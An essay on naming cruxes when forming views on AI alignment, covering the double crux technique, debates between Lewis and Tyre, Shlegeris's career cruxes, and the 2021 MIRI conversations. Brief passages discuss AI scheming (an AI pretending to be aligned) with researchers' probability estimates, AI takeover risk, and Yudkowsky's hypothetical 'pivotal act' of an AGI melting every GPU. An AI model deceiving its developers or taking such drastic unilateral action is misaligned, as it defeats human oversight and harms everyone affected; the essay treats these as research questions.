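# Naming cruxes when forming views on AI alignment

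## What is a crux, and do people's beliefs really have them?

A belief is a crux for a conclusion if someone who gave up the belief would also give up the conclusion, or change it a great deal. This use of the word spread to AI alignment researchers from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Some of them now try to name their cruxes when they form a view, choose a project or argue with a colleague.

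AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. Observation settles few of the field's large disputes. Researchers run experiments on current models, but many of their disagreements are about models that nobody has built yet, and applying today's results to those models requires an assumption about how far behaviour carries over. A system that was hiding its aims might also look, for a while, much like one that wasn't. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traced about 7,500 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI back to the points where the reasoning parted. Many of those points were claims that are not easy to look up: 40.1% were about cause and effect, against a base rate of 28.6%, and 25.7% were forecasts, against a base rate of 10.7%.

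Two people in such a dispute can still ask what each would have to learn to change sides. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux* (2016) gave the first full public account of CFAR's technique for doing this. Sabien hoped it would help with hard subjects, including existential risk. LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts the essay, now shows the date 2 January 2017, but an older listing from the site has the correct date, 29 November 2016. A post of 3 December 2016 on CFAR's new focus and AI safety already linked to the essay.

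### Sabien's technique

The technique responds to a familiar kind of argument, in which two people repeat their conclusions at each other. Someone who wants to win has a reason to hide the beliefs their conclusion depends on, because the other side would attack them. Sabien's version for the CFAR handbook describes an arguer who hides the real crux in a list of eleven supporting points and hopes the opponent will waste time on the rest. But people know the structure of their own beliefs far better than an opponent can guess it. If both want the right answer, they can save a lot of effort by telling each other which beliefs their conclusions depend on.

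Sabien's example is whether middle school students should wear uniforms. Call that claim A. A supporter might hold A because of another claim, B: uniforms soften class distinctions, since rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. If learning that B is false would be enough to make the supporter drop A, then B is a crux for the supporter. Now suppose the opponent thinks B is wishful thinking, but would come round to uniforms on learning that it is true. That makes B a double crux, a crux that two people share but answer in opposite ways. (The technique for finding one has the same name.)

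The supporter accepts "if not B, then not A", and the opponent accepts "if B, then A". Together, these mean that A is true if and only if B is. Sabien counts reaching this point as a success in itself, which is odd because nobody has yet checked whether B is true. But the dispute over policy has become a question about how clothing affects students, which somebody could study.

The handbook procedure has five steps:

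1. Find a disagreement. The two people may hold opposite views, or may hold the same view with different confidence, say 60% against 90%.
2. Operationalise it, which means restating a vague claim so that an observation could show it true or false. "Uniforms make students feel better about themselves" is too loose, and a claim about the number of bullying incidents would be better. Sabien also recommends specific test cases, and arguing about what to do rather than about which of two things is better.
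3. Seek double cruxes. Each person can list cruxes alone and then compare lists, or the pair can work aloud, stating what they believe, why, and what it would take to make them stop.
4. Resonate. Both people imagine B true and then false, and notice whether A really moves with it. A lingering hesitation suggests that something else is holding A up.
5. Repeat. Often B is still too broad to check, so the pair look for a crux C beneath it, then perhaps a D, until they reach something they can research or test.

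The second step, operationalising the disagreement, matters more than its place in the list suggests. The handbook describes how analysts under Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s, all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but meant probabilities from 20% to 80%. Eli Tyre, in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, attributes about 60% of the technique's power to being specific, and estimates that around half of disagreements disappear once people operationalise them. Tyre, who taught the class at CFAR and worked on it for years, does not endorse following the five steps in order. In Tyre's experience, people usually find a double crux when one makes a point and the other stops to ask, "would that change my mind?"

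Much of Sabien's advice also works for a person alone. When someone can't answer "why do I believe this?", Sabien suggests describing the better world that the policy would bring about, since this often reveals the causal story behind the belief. Narrowing the question also helps. "How much of our next $10,000 should go to research rather than advertising?" is easier to answer than "which matters more?" Another exercise is to assert something bold, such as that uniforms would halve bullying, and notice what objection comes to mind. People who plan to compare notes should write down their own cruxes before the other person's list can influence them.

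A first list of cruxes may still be wrong, and there is some evidence of this in language models. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which questions their forecasts would depend on. They then collected many forecasts of the same event and extracted the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. Before one college basketball game, a model named free-throw shooting as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts disagreed on questions such as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. In that example, the predicted and extracted cruxes overlapped less than they would have with randomly shuffled labels. People may do better or worse at this, but the result is a reason to take the fourth step seriously.

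### The test in probabilities

Sabien's definition of a crux is all or nothing, but most people hold most views with some intermediate credence (the probability they give to a claim). The definition extends easily to credences. If P(A|B) is someone's credence in A supposing B is true, and P(A|not B) is their credence in A supposing B is false, then B is a crux for A when these two numbers are far apart, though how far is a matter of judgement.

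Consider a researcher deciding whether to go into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Let A be "I should work on interpretability" and B be "its tools will detect hidden goals in stronger models". Suppose the researcher gives B a probability of 0.6, and would put A at 0.8 if B were true and at 0.2 if it were false. The current credence in A is then the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each:

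P(A) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

If B is false, confidence in A drops from 0.56 to 0.2, and the researcher should probably do something else. By contrast, a claim such as "interpretability jobs will be easy to find" might put confidence in A at 0.58 if true and 0.53 if false. That claim is a consideration, which is a reason that raises or lowers confidence in a conclusion without necessarily deciding it.

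The gap between the two conditional numbers does not show whether B is worth investigating, because that also depends on how uncertain B is. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a test of how well language models pick informative questions, handle this with a measure called value of information. It is the amount by which learning the answer to B would, on average, reduce uncertainty about A:

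VOI = H(P(A)) − P(B) × H(P(A|B)) − P(not B) × H(P(A|not B))

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a 50% credence and zero for certainty. In the interpretability example, the value is about 0.27 bits. If the researcher were already 98% sure of B and the conditional numbers were unchanged, the value would fall to about 0.02 bits. B would still be a crux, but after a month spent checking it, the researcher would probably hold much the same view.

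### Lewis's objection

All of this assumes that beliefs have cruxes. Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health and often argued with philosophers, objected in October 2017 that beliefs about difficult questions mostly don't. His own views on whether God exists, or whether the UK's top rate of income tax should rise, rested on many considerations on both sides, so losing the most important one might not change his conclusion. If it is rare for one person to have a single crux, it must be rarer for two people to share one.

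A person can have good reasons for a belief, and be able to list them all, without any one of them being close to a crux. Suppose someone starts with a 50% credence in A and has eight independent considerations in its favour. Independent pieces of evidence add when measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of a claim. On this scale, a 50% credence is zero. If each consideration is worth 0.5, the total is 4, a credence of 98.2%. Removing one lowers the total to 3.5, or 97.1%. If one instead pointed the other way with equal strength, the total would be 3, or 95.3%.

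Sabien anticipated something like this in the 2016 essay, which allows for a person who has eight "co-cruxes", any five of which are sufficient. Sabien's advice is to say so and carry on. Tyre calls the general case conjunctive cruxes, meaning two or more beliefs that would change the conclusion only if the person gave them all up. Sabien's handbook has what looks like an example, in which a believer in dress codes thinks they reduce distraction and weaken social divisions, and might reconsider if neither were true. In the eight-part sum, someone who acts on A only above 90% would stop after losing four considerations, which leaves 88.1%. Any four therefore form a conjunctive crux, but there are seventy such sets, so this is not much help in deciding what to discuss first.

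Lewis's second complaint was about symmetry. Lewis and Carl Shulman had a bet on the quality of the research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind substantially, but Shulman, on losing, might reasonably have kept a favourable view of MIRI on other grounds. The same fact can be a crux for one person and only a consideration for the other, in which case the pair have no double crux.

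The objection also applies to strength of belief. Talk of changing one's mind draws attention to the moment a credence crosses 50%, but for most practical purposes the difference between 51% and near-certainty matters far more than the difference between 49% and 51%. Lewis expected to disagree more with a convinced atheist than with a doubter who leaned slightly towards theism. In the sum above, the small drop from 98.2% to 97.1% raises the chance of being wrong by more than half, from 1.8% to 2.9%. That matters if being wrong means a catastrophe, but a search for beliefs that would flip the verdict would miss it.

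Lewis added a test that readers can try on themselves. If B is a crux for A in the strict sense, meaning that you would have to reject A if B were false, you shouldn't be more confident of A than of B. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, and names as a crux the claim that it would cause a recession, cannot consistently give the recession only 60%. Lewis predicted that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the technique would break this rule, because people who say "crux" usually mean "strong consideration". The probabilistic test is looser, since it lets A keep some credence when B is false. But loosening the test also makes a crux less distinct from the strong considerations that Lewis wanted to talk about.

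His alternative was to rank considerations by how far each would move one's credence, as Lewis had seen able philosophers do. Two people whose credences differ each offer the considerations that weigh most with them. They rank these by how much their credence depends on each one, how much they disagree about it, and how likely either is to change their mind about it. Then they work down the list, moving on when the next item looks more promising, and stop when reading a book would teach them more than further discussion would. No consideration has to be decisive, and the two people need not care about the same ones.

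How likely people are to change their minds about each crux can completely reorder the list. When a utilitarian and a deontologist (someone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences) argue about euthanasia, their ethical theories may well be a double crux. Suppose that giving up the theory would move one of them by 40 percentage points, but that one conversation has a 2% chance of achieving this. The expected movement is 0.8 points. A factual claim that would move the same person by 10 points, with a 30% chance of a change of mind, has an expected movement of 3 points. Lewis's philosophers discuss the factual claim rather than the theory.

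### Tyre's reply

Tyre accepted much of this, including the point about asymmetry, but thought Lewis underestimated how often a crux underlies a long list of reasons. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree strongly about something that depends on fifty factors, and most of the factors point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. If the factors were independent, this would be a remarkable coincidence. It is more likely that Alice holds some further belief that Bob does not, and that this belief affects how she judges many of the factors. Tyre calls this the generating belief and regards it as the crux.

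In replying to Lewis, Tyre gave a toy example. A person has many reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared: textbooks, experiments at school, trust in science generally. Refuting any one of them would hardly affect the belief. But if the person discovered that they were standing on the moon, all of the reasons would become irrelevant at once, even though the textbooks would still be accurate about Earth. Nobody lists "I am on Earth" among their reasons, so a background belief like this is easy to overlook, and two people can trade evidence for an hour without noticing that they differ on it.

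If instead all eight considerations favour A only because of one generating belief, giving up that belief removes all eight, so the log-odds fall from 4 to 0 and the credence from 98.2% to 50%. If only five depend on it, the credence falls to 81.8%, still a much larger drop than losing any single consideration could cause.

If the considerations share a source, the person should not have reached 98.2% by adding them up. Suppose the generating belief is itself only 80% likely. The right credence in A is then 0.8 × 98.2% + 0.2 × 50%, or 88.6%. Someone who feels sure of A because eight arguments support it may have counted one argument eight times, so it is worth looking for a generating belief even when nobody disagrees.

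Tyre's argument makes a common source likely when two people differ sharply on many points, but it doesn't guarantee that either of them can put that source into words or test it. Lewis suspected that many lasting disagreements come down to differing "priors", a mixture of experience, intuition and private evidence, and a generating belief could be a prior of this kind. Tyre thinks people can nearly always draw such intuitions out by running through enough examples, but acknowledges that spending so much time looking for cruxes might make them seem common. Tyre also says that conjunctive cruxes are common, and sometimes uses a method close to Lewis's, writing down all the key considerations and taking them one at a time.

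Tyre and Lewis also had different disputes in mind. Tyre's ideal case is two people with strong intuitions who must make one real decision together. A CFAR staff member who signs as Dan gave similar examples of two co-founders disagreeing about what their start-up should focus on, and two LessWrong users disagreeing about whether to revive the old site or build a new one. People in that position usually share most of their goals and much of their information, and they haven't spent years collecting arguments, so one unshared assumption can easily explain their whole disagreement. Lewis was thinking of questions like the existence of God, where the experts on both sides already know the main arguments and differ over how much weight each deserves. A single decisive consideration would be surprising in such a dispute, because it would have to be one that experts know about and yet remain unmoved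 by.

Prices on prediction markets, which pool the judgements of many traders, behave more as Lewis would expect. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to propose an event for each of 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Each event had to resolve within a month and be likely to shift the odds. They measured how far the price moved when the event resolved. The strongest model scored an average of 0.016 bits, Reber and colleagues note, against 0.007 for a baseline that picked the moment at random. For a question at even odds, 0.016 bits is a move from 50% to about 57%. The imaginary crux about interpretability scored 0.27 bits. This is only weak evidence about how people's beliefs are structured, because the models may have chosen their events badly and an average can hide a few large jumps.

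Alignment has disputes of both sorts. Well-read people weigh dozens of considerations when estimating how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Lewis's ranking seems the better tool for that question, used while watching for a belief that generates several of the considerations. Deciding whether to spend the next year on interpretability is closer to the co-founders' problem, and a researcher may have a clear crux for that choice without having one for the likelihood of catastrophe.

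## How does one person use cruxes to form a view on alignment?

Someone choosing a research topic can look for cruxes without having anyone to argue with. Several people have published exercises for this, though not all of them use the word. In 2022 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, posted a few dozen *Alignment research exercises*. Most are technical problems, and Ngo never tells readers to list their cruxes, but a few of the exercises train the same skill. One is to describe what it might look like for the circuits hypothesis to be false. This hypothesis holds that neural networks build complex concepts out of simpler ones, through small groups of connected neurons that researchers can identify and understand. Readers need to be able to describe how the hypothesis might fail before they can say what result would change their mind about it. In another exercise, readers put their own estimates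 into Ajeya Cotra's timeline model, which forecasts transformative AI from the computing power needed to train a network as large as a human brain. They can then change one estimate at a time to see which ones change the forecast date.

In the first week of his eight-week *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Ngo asks for the most plausible ways the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will eventually transform the world could be false, and how likely each is. AGI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Ngo also suggests considering what evidence would change one's expectations about when AGI will arrive.

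The course ends with a project of at least ten hours. One option is to make forecasts about AI that are concrete enough to score, and to predict what would significantly change one's mind. Another is to pick a key belief that affects what one would research, or whether to research alignment at all, then review the literature and write up the strongest evidence. This second project requires participants to investigate a crux as well as name it. These are two of twelve suggestions, and participants can choose others, such as training a neural network.

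A participant in the first round of the course described discovering that they had always assumed AGI would be goal-directed. Training an AI involves an objective function, a formula that scores its performance, so they thought a superintelligence would optimise the world to suit that formula. They learned from one of the course readings that this did not follow. They did not say whether this changed their view of the risk, so it is unclear whether the belief was a crux in the strict sense, but many arguments that AI could take over depend on it. The participant also noticed that the required readings in the revised course relied on the same assumption. Ngo agreed and swapped in a report by Joe Carlsmith that examines the question, though a later version of the course lists the report as further reading.

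In the winter of 2023–24, MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, built each of its weekly strategy discussions around one crux. Its reviewers had found that the previous group was much better at writing concrete research plans than at explaining how the research would help. One discussion question was what observations would convince you that AGI was less than ten years, five years or six months away.

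### Shlegeris's five cruxes

Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, went through his full list of cruxes in a January 2020 talk to Stanford's effective altruism club, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. He wanted to present the argument that moved him, including the parts he found unconvincing. As a teenager he had accepted a looser argument, that powerful AI would change the world and nobody knew how to align it, so somebody should work on that. He later saw that this left out steps. For example, AI safety would not be important now if AGI were 500 years away and people were going to run scanned human brains on computers in 20. So he wrote down every step, with question marks where he had no answer.

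| Belief | Confidence | If it were false |
|---|---|---|
| AGI would transform a world like today's | 95% | Little would change, for example because AGI cost $500,000 an hour to run |
| AGI is plausible within 50 years, and will come before anything else as disruptive | 60% | He would rethink his life plans, or perhaps work on whatever was coming first |
| Technical research done now can help | 70% | Early work might still help to build up the field |
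| Developers will use good alignment solutions | 70% | Humanity might die despite having a solution |
| His own research is the useful kind | 50% | He did not say, but the other job he mentioned considering was recruiting people to the field |

Shlegeris raised objections to his own steps. He objected to the third step on the grounds that many problems solve themselves. For example, nobody needs to campaign for enough food on a spaceship to Mars, because astronauts don't want to starve. He also couldn't name a clear case of someone usefully solving a technical problem 20 years early. He defended the step by arguing that researchers cannot yet solve even easier versions of the problem. He wouldn't know how to safely use an infinitely fast computer to develop a drug, and he thought real machine learning systems would be harder to align than that.

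Each percentage assumes that the earlier beliefs are true, so Shlegeris multiplied them:

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14

He noted that he was somewhat more enthusiastic about the work than 14% suggests. The number is also rough, because he regarded the 70% for the third belief as more of a weighting than a probability.

Shlegeris's fifth belief was his weakest. By the value-of-information measure that Dai and colleagues use, and treating the five beliefs as independent, finding out whether it was true would have been worth about 0.16 bits, compared with 0.01 for the first. He spent most of the talk on the first three, and gave the fifth only a few sentences because MIRI kept much of its research private. When a student asked how he chose technical work, he said that he mostly trusted Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. He had once had to choose between MIRI and working for Paul Christiano, another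 alignment researcher. He thought that Soares, Christiano and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky were all much smarter than he was, and two of the three were at MIRI. Naming the fifth belief as a crux had shown him where his case was weakest, but he still relied largely on other people's judgement for his confidence in it.

### What has happened since

Within a year, MIRI published news that bore on the fifth belief. Its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the research he had been most excited about, part of a programme begun in 2017, had "largely failed". Some staff were leaving. Soares didn't know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. MIRI did not say who had worked on what, so it is unclear whether that research included Shlegeris's project. But Shlegeris's main reason for doing the work had been Soares's judgement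 about which research was promising, and Soares had now changed his mind about the research that had excited him most.

Shlegeris later became chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an applied alignment research lab, and was leading its interpretability work by the time he appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He changed projects but stayed in the field, as one would expect if the fifth belief was a crux for "I should do this research" but not for "I should work on AI safety".

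The second belief looks stronger now than in 2020, when Shlegeris gave AGI about a 70% chance of arriving within 50 years. In June 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gave a 50% chance by 2034 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Shlegeris had thought that if something else came before AGI, it would most likely be a biological catastrophe. COVID-19 spread around the world within weeks of his talk, but it killed far fewer than the billion people he had mentioned as a threshold.

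Shlegeris's opinion on the fourth belief seems to have shifted, though no single event tested it. In 2020 he thought that if most American billionaires were able to rule the world, there was at least a 70% chance of it going well. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), he considered dangerous concentrations of human power, and bad decisions by people who stay in control, about as large a source of uncertainty about the future as AI takeover. He also said he no longer assumes, as he once did, that the future would be very good if AI didn't kill everyone. That assumption was not among the five beliefs, but it affects how much good preventing a takeover would do.

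MIRI's failure is also slight evidence against the third belief, since its project was an attempt to lay foundations early. The first belief will be hard to test until AGI exists. Shlegeris expected to find within a year that many of the things he had said were dumb, but he does not appear to have published a second set of numbers. Some of the numbers would be hard to update, because it is unclear what result would count against a belief like "my research is the good kind".

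### Nanda's method

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, teaches a procedure for making such a list. Take a claim, set a timer for five minutes, break the claim into sub-claims, then break those down too. Nanda calls this zooming in. His example is the claim that it is valuable to work on reducing existential risk from AGI, which he splits into four:

1. AGI will probably arrive within 50 years.
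2. If people build it, it will by default probably want to do things that would cause an existential catastrophe.
3. If it wants to, it will probably succeed.
4. There are things people can do today to make this less likely.

A person can leave each sub-claim to examine later. Nanda advises people to understand an argument before evaluating it, since doing both at once makes it easy to agree with something familiar or dismiss something strange. Understanding an argument means being able to explain how it fits together, filling any gaps charitably. A person can then start evaluating it by spending another five minutes listing as many counter-arguments as possible and keeping the good ones. A claim that stays confusing should stay on the list, marked as confusing.

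Nanda doesn't expect this to produce very accurate views. He thinks a majority vote among five respected alignment researchers would be right more often than most people's own reasoning. He is also more impressed by a newcomer who can explain what those five believe than by one with confident opinions. By that standard, Shlegeris did nothing wrong in relying on Soares, especially since he was open about it.

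A commenter who had spent months forming their own view objected that the hard part is finding the right sub-claims. They argued that a beginner's first two levels will be bad and will change, so the method works better for extending a view than for building one. Nanda's and Shlegeris's lists do differ a good deal. Nanda has separate claims about what AGI would want and whether it would get it, and Shlegeris has neither. Shlegeris asks whether developers would use a solution, which someone following Nanda's list would not consider until they broke down its fourth claim. A person can check every item on a list and still miss a crux because the way they divided up the argument left it out.

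### A crux for the argument, or for the conclusion?

If any of Nanda's four claims is false, his argument fails. Work on AI risk could still be worthwhile, because there may be other arguments for it. Someone who stopped believing that AGI would want to cause a catastrophe might still worry that people would use it to seize power. For that person, the second claim is a crux for Nanda's argument but not for its conclusion.

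One commenter on Shlegeris's talk made the same point about themselves, saying that only his first two beliefs were cruxes for them. Even if today's research does not solve alignment, it could train people who will find solutions later, earn safety researchers a hearing from AI developers, and clarify which systems are dangerous. Suppose that, if the first two beliefs are true, there is an even chance that these benefits alone justify the work, whatever happens to the other three beliefs. The chance that the work is worthwhile is then:

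0.95 × 0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5)] ≈ 0.35

If the fifth belief turns out false, this falls to 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 29%. In Shlegeris's original chain it would fall from 14% to zero. The fifth belief is now a consideration, while the first two are still cruxes, because the total falls to zero if either is false. The extra route also raises the total, so multiplying out a single chain underestimates the chance that the work is worthwhile if there are other arguments for it.

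It helps to ask of each premise, "if this were false, what would I do instead?", because asking only whether the argument would survive makes every premise look decisive. MATS asks a similar question about Holden Karnofsky's case that AI could defeat humanity: which sets of premises would have to be false for the conclusion no longer to follow? Asking about sets allows for conjunctive cruxes, which someone checking premises one at a time would miss.

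Whether a short timeline is a crux also depends on whose decision it is. It can be a crux for one person's career without being a crux for whether anybody should do the work. According to one comment in the discussion of Shlegeris's second belief, timelines alone would change the writer's position only if the chance of transformative AI within 50 years were below roughly 10%. According to another, even at 2%, someone allocating the whole effective altruism movement's resources should want perhaps 20 to 30 people looking into it.

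### Has anyone gone back to their list?

No alignment researcher seems to have publicly reported in 2025 or 2026 whether they had updated on cruxes they listed in advance, though such a report could easily be buried in a comment thread. The closest example is Greenblatt's *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), subtitled "A quantitative description of how I expect to change my mind." Scheming here means a misaligned AI plotting against its developers, for instance by pretending to be aligned. Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood, gave about a 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming. He wanted to know beforehand how much of this uncertainty later evidence would resolve. In the podcast with Shlegeris, he gave a 35% chance of a misaligned AI takeover, but that is a different question, so it doesn't show whether he had updated as he expected.

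Retrospectives are easier to find. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives a similar estimate of about 15%, down from the 25% its author "might have guessed in 2022". *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* describes another researcher's move from a view close to MIRI's in 2018 towards slower takeoff and shorter timelines. These accounts show that people change their minds. But both researchers are reconstructing their old views after seeing the evidence, and a reader can't tell what they would have counted as evidence beforehand.

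The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, has started collecting forum posts that state cruxes, conditions for a change of mind or similar open questions. Its *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer* covers about 39 posts from April 2024 to April 2026. The Unjournal spent an hour or two on it with AI help and calls the coverage patchy. The explorer lists each post's crux and what would change the author's view, but has no column for whether that view ever changed.

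## What did naming cruxes achieve in the 2021 MIRI conversations?

In September 2021 Ngo began a series of text conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky on a Discord server that MIRI had set up so its researchers could argue about AGI with people from other groups. Nate Soares moderated, mostly by calling breaks and suggesting what to discuss next. Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn and others commented. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah later held their own conversations with Yudkowsky. MIRI deliberately published the raw logs. Nobody followed Sabien's five steps, but the participants often talked about cruxes, and readers can see what happened each time someone named one.

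### Ngo's two cruxes

On 5 September Ngo opened by agreeing that humans would find it very hard to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AIs to do most of the work at some point. Yudkowsky replied that he expected too many groups to have code that could destroy the world between three months and two years after someone built AGI. He thought somebody would have to use an AGI to prevent this, which he called a pivotal act. His usual example was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He said he had a safer act in mind but did not want to name it.

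Ngo suggested another pivotal act, in which an AI would make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be even more dangerous than designing the tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought anyone who could do that safely could do something easier first. Ngo called this "a crux on my end".

If Yudkowsky was right, AIs could not do most of the work until humans had already solved much of the problem. But neither man said what observation would show who was right. Ngo asked whether AIs that solve intellectual problems might be safer than AIs that act in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, and that the danger comes from a powerful mind thinking about subjects in which harmful strategies are easy to find.

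A few minutes later, Ngo proposed that AIs might understand the world much better than humans while being much less agentic, and asked, "Is this a crux for you?" By "agentic" he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time, though he said the word needed a better definition.

Yudkowsky did say what would surprise him. He thought that hard problems require search, which means considering possible actions, predicting their results, and picking one whose result scores highly. He would learn something very new if somebody showed him that such problems were not about search. This is hard to turn into a test, because he didn't say which problems he meant or how an observer could tell whether a system was searching. He and Ngo already disagreed about their best example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Ngo took it as some evidence that a system could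 reason without being very agentic. Yudkowsky thought it had memorised a great many shallow patterns, so its lack of agency was little evidence about a real AGI.

Yudkowsky believed people would need homework exercises to see what he meant, but he hadn't worked out which ones to set, so he offered an analogy instead. Nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought the same was true of science and taking over the world.

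Ngo asked about a clearer example, an AI that was far better than humans at proving theorems but had no goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky's view did not rule this out. He said that if a theorem could save the world, building such an AI would immediately become the obvious line of research, but he couldn't think of a theorem that would. Both could describe this case precisely, but they did not disagree about it much.

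Near the end of the session, Yudkowsky brought up a crux of his own. He said many people are optimistic because they think less dangerous uses of AGI could save the world. This crux might have been worth pursuing, since Ngo had just complained that talk of pivotal acts assumes that doom is the default outcome. But they agreed to stick to one line of discussion, partly to keep the log publishable, and Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's framing for the time being.

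### Yudkowsky's request about summaries

In a note added on 6 November, Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarise the dialogue by saying what his "main idea" was. He explained that he spends his time wherever the other person is stuck, which differs from person to person. In earlier years he often had to argue that superintelligence was possible at all. In the second conversation, his 14 September discussion with Ngo, he had complained that Ngo was treating recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter, as the basis of his whole view. He said he had argued for it at length because others doubted it, and they had drawn the same conclusion.

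The request is compatible with Sabien's technique, since a double crux belongs to a particular pair of people. But it is a good reason not to treat a crux from one conversation as the foundation of someone's view. Refuting Yudkowsky on automated alignment research might greatly relieve Ngo but leave Yudkowsky almost as pessimistic as before, because, as he told Ngo, eliminating five reasons for failure doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

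Suppose there are seven independent obstacles. Five of them each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other two each have a 90% chance. The total risk is:

1 − 0.8⁵ × 0.1² ≈ 99.7%

Removing all five smaller obstacles only lowers this to 99%. Removing one of the two large ones lowers it to 96.7%, but removing both lowers it to 67%. The two large obstacles are a conjunctive crux, which someone looking for a single crux would miss.

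Still, a critic needs to know which claims would matter most if they were wrong. Someone with no single main idea can tell the critic by naming the two large obstacles, but Yudkowsky's request gives no such guidance. On 14 September, Yudkowsky himself worried that the conversation had become too general, and asked for specific ideas that he could refute.

### What changed their minds

Some of the disagreement turned out to be about the word "miracle". Yudkowsky had said that humanity should prepare for one, and Ngo took this to mean an event with negligible probability. Yudkowsky meant a surprise that broke his model in a helpful way. He put the chance of being saved by one below 10%, but wouldn't give an exact number. Ngo then said he was "significantly less confident" about how much they disagreed, at least about how AI would think. Soares suggested that a key crux was whether researchers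 would have a fairly long period to learn to align AI before it became dangerous. That is closer to a forecast than Ngo's question about agency, although "fairly long" still needs a number.

Yudkowsky conceded that when he argued with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, he had concentrated on self-improvement and overlooked the possibility that AI would advance quickly just because people used more computing power. He said he could plausibly be wrong about other things in a similar way, but he did not become more hopeful about alignment.

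In a write-up dated 25 September, Ngo reported that he had found the arguments about search less convincing than he expected. He still came to think the risk from AI was higher than he had previously believed, because his view of governments had changed. He had made a rough scale of how much competent effort governments had put into past problems, from bans on chemical weapons through the Apollo programme to the Second World War, and had looked up what some of these efforts cost. When he placed possible AI policies on this scale, they seemed to need too much effort to justify his original optimism. He called the placements "wild speculations", but they influenced him more than the arguments about his two cruxes had.

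Yudkowsky also changed his mind slightly about controlling AI chips, which he had thought would take international cooperation on the scale of the Second World War. Shulman pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on one Dutch maker of lithography machines, ASML. Yudkowsky then updated "somewhat", to the scale of the First World War. Lewis would probably have expected this, since he thought factual considerations were often more productive to discuss than deep commitments.

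Yudkowsky had mixed feelings about the format. He came with guesses about where Ngo was stuck, while Ngo came with questions, and he thought this made his own answers look evasive. He wrote that it would have looked better if both had first stated their positions. This is close to Sabien's advice to write down cruxes before comparing them. Tallinn said he had learned a few new things. A later reviewer on LessWrong loved the logs but found the arguments "kind of closed off", because people who accept them have little common ground on what to do next.

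At least one reader moved towards the pessimists' view in the comments. He asked why alignment should be harder for an AI to learn than competence, given that both reality and human values are complicated. Another commenter replied that almost any complex long-term reward encourages competence, but very few encourage alignment. The reader changed his view after failing to find a natural counterexample.

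### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the pace of AI progress. Christiano expected companies to scale up existing methods, and the effects to grow fairly predictably over decades. Yudkowsky expected AGI to arrive by surprise and soon become powerful enough to save or destroy the world. In autumn 2021 they tried to find predictions they disagreed on.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found very few cruxes. Yudkowsky proposed events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect that either, at least until after humanity had faced the main danger. Christiano was willing to bet that the world economy would grow very fast before the end of the world, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the end was close.

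Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, for their bet. Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would be able to win a gold medal within the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem.

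Christiano looked for evidence because he had to choose a number. He had at first ruled out 2025, but within the week he looked up past problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate a lot. He also forecast how his probabilities would change if an AI did win gold. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", the sudden kind that Yudkowsky expected, from 30% to perhaps 50%.

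He warned that the bet would say little about the deeper dispute. It mostly tested his intuition about theorem-proving, a field he had never worked in and one with almost no trend to extrapolate. The value-of-information formula that Dai and colleagues use gives a similar answer. If Christiano's 30% already took account of the 8% chance of a gold, he must have expected to drop to about 28% without one. Learning the result was therefore worth:

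H(0.30) − 0.08 × H(0.50) − 0.92 × H(0.283) ≈ 0.011 bits

This is even less than the 0.016 bits that the strongest model averaged on Polymarket, mainly because Christiano thought a gold was so unlikely.

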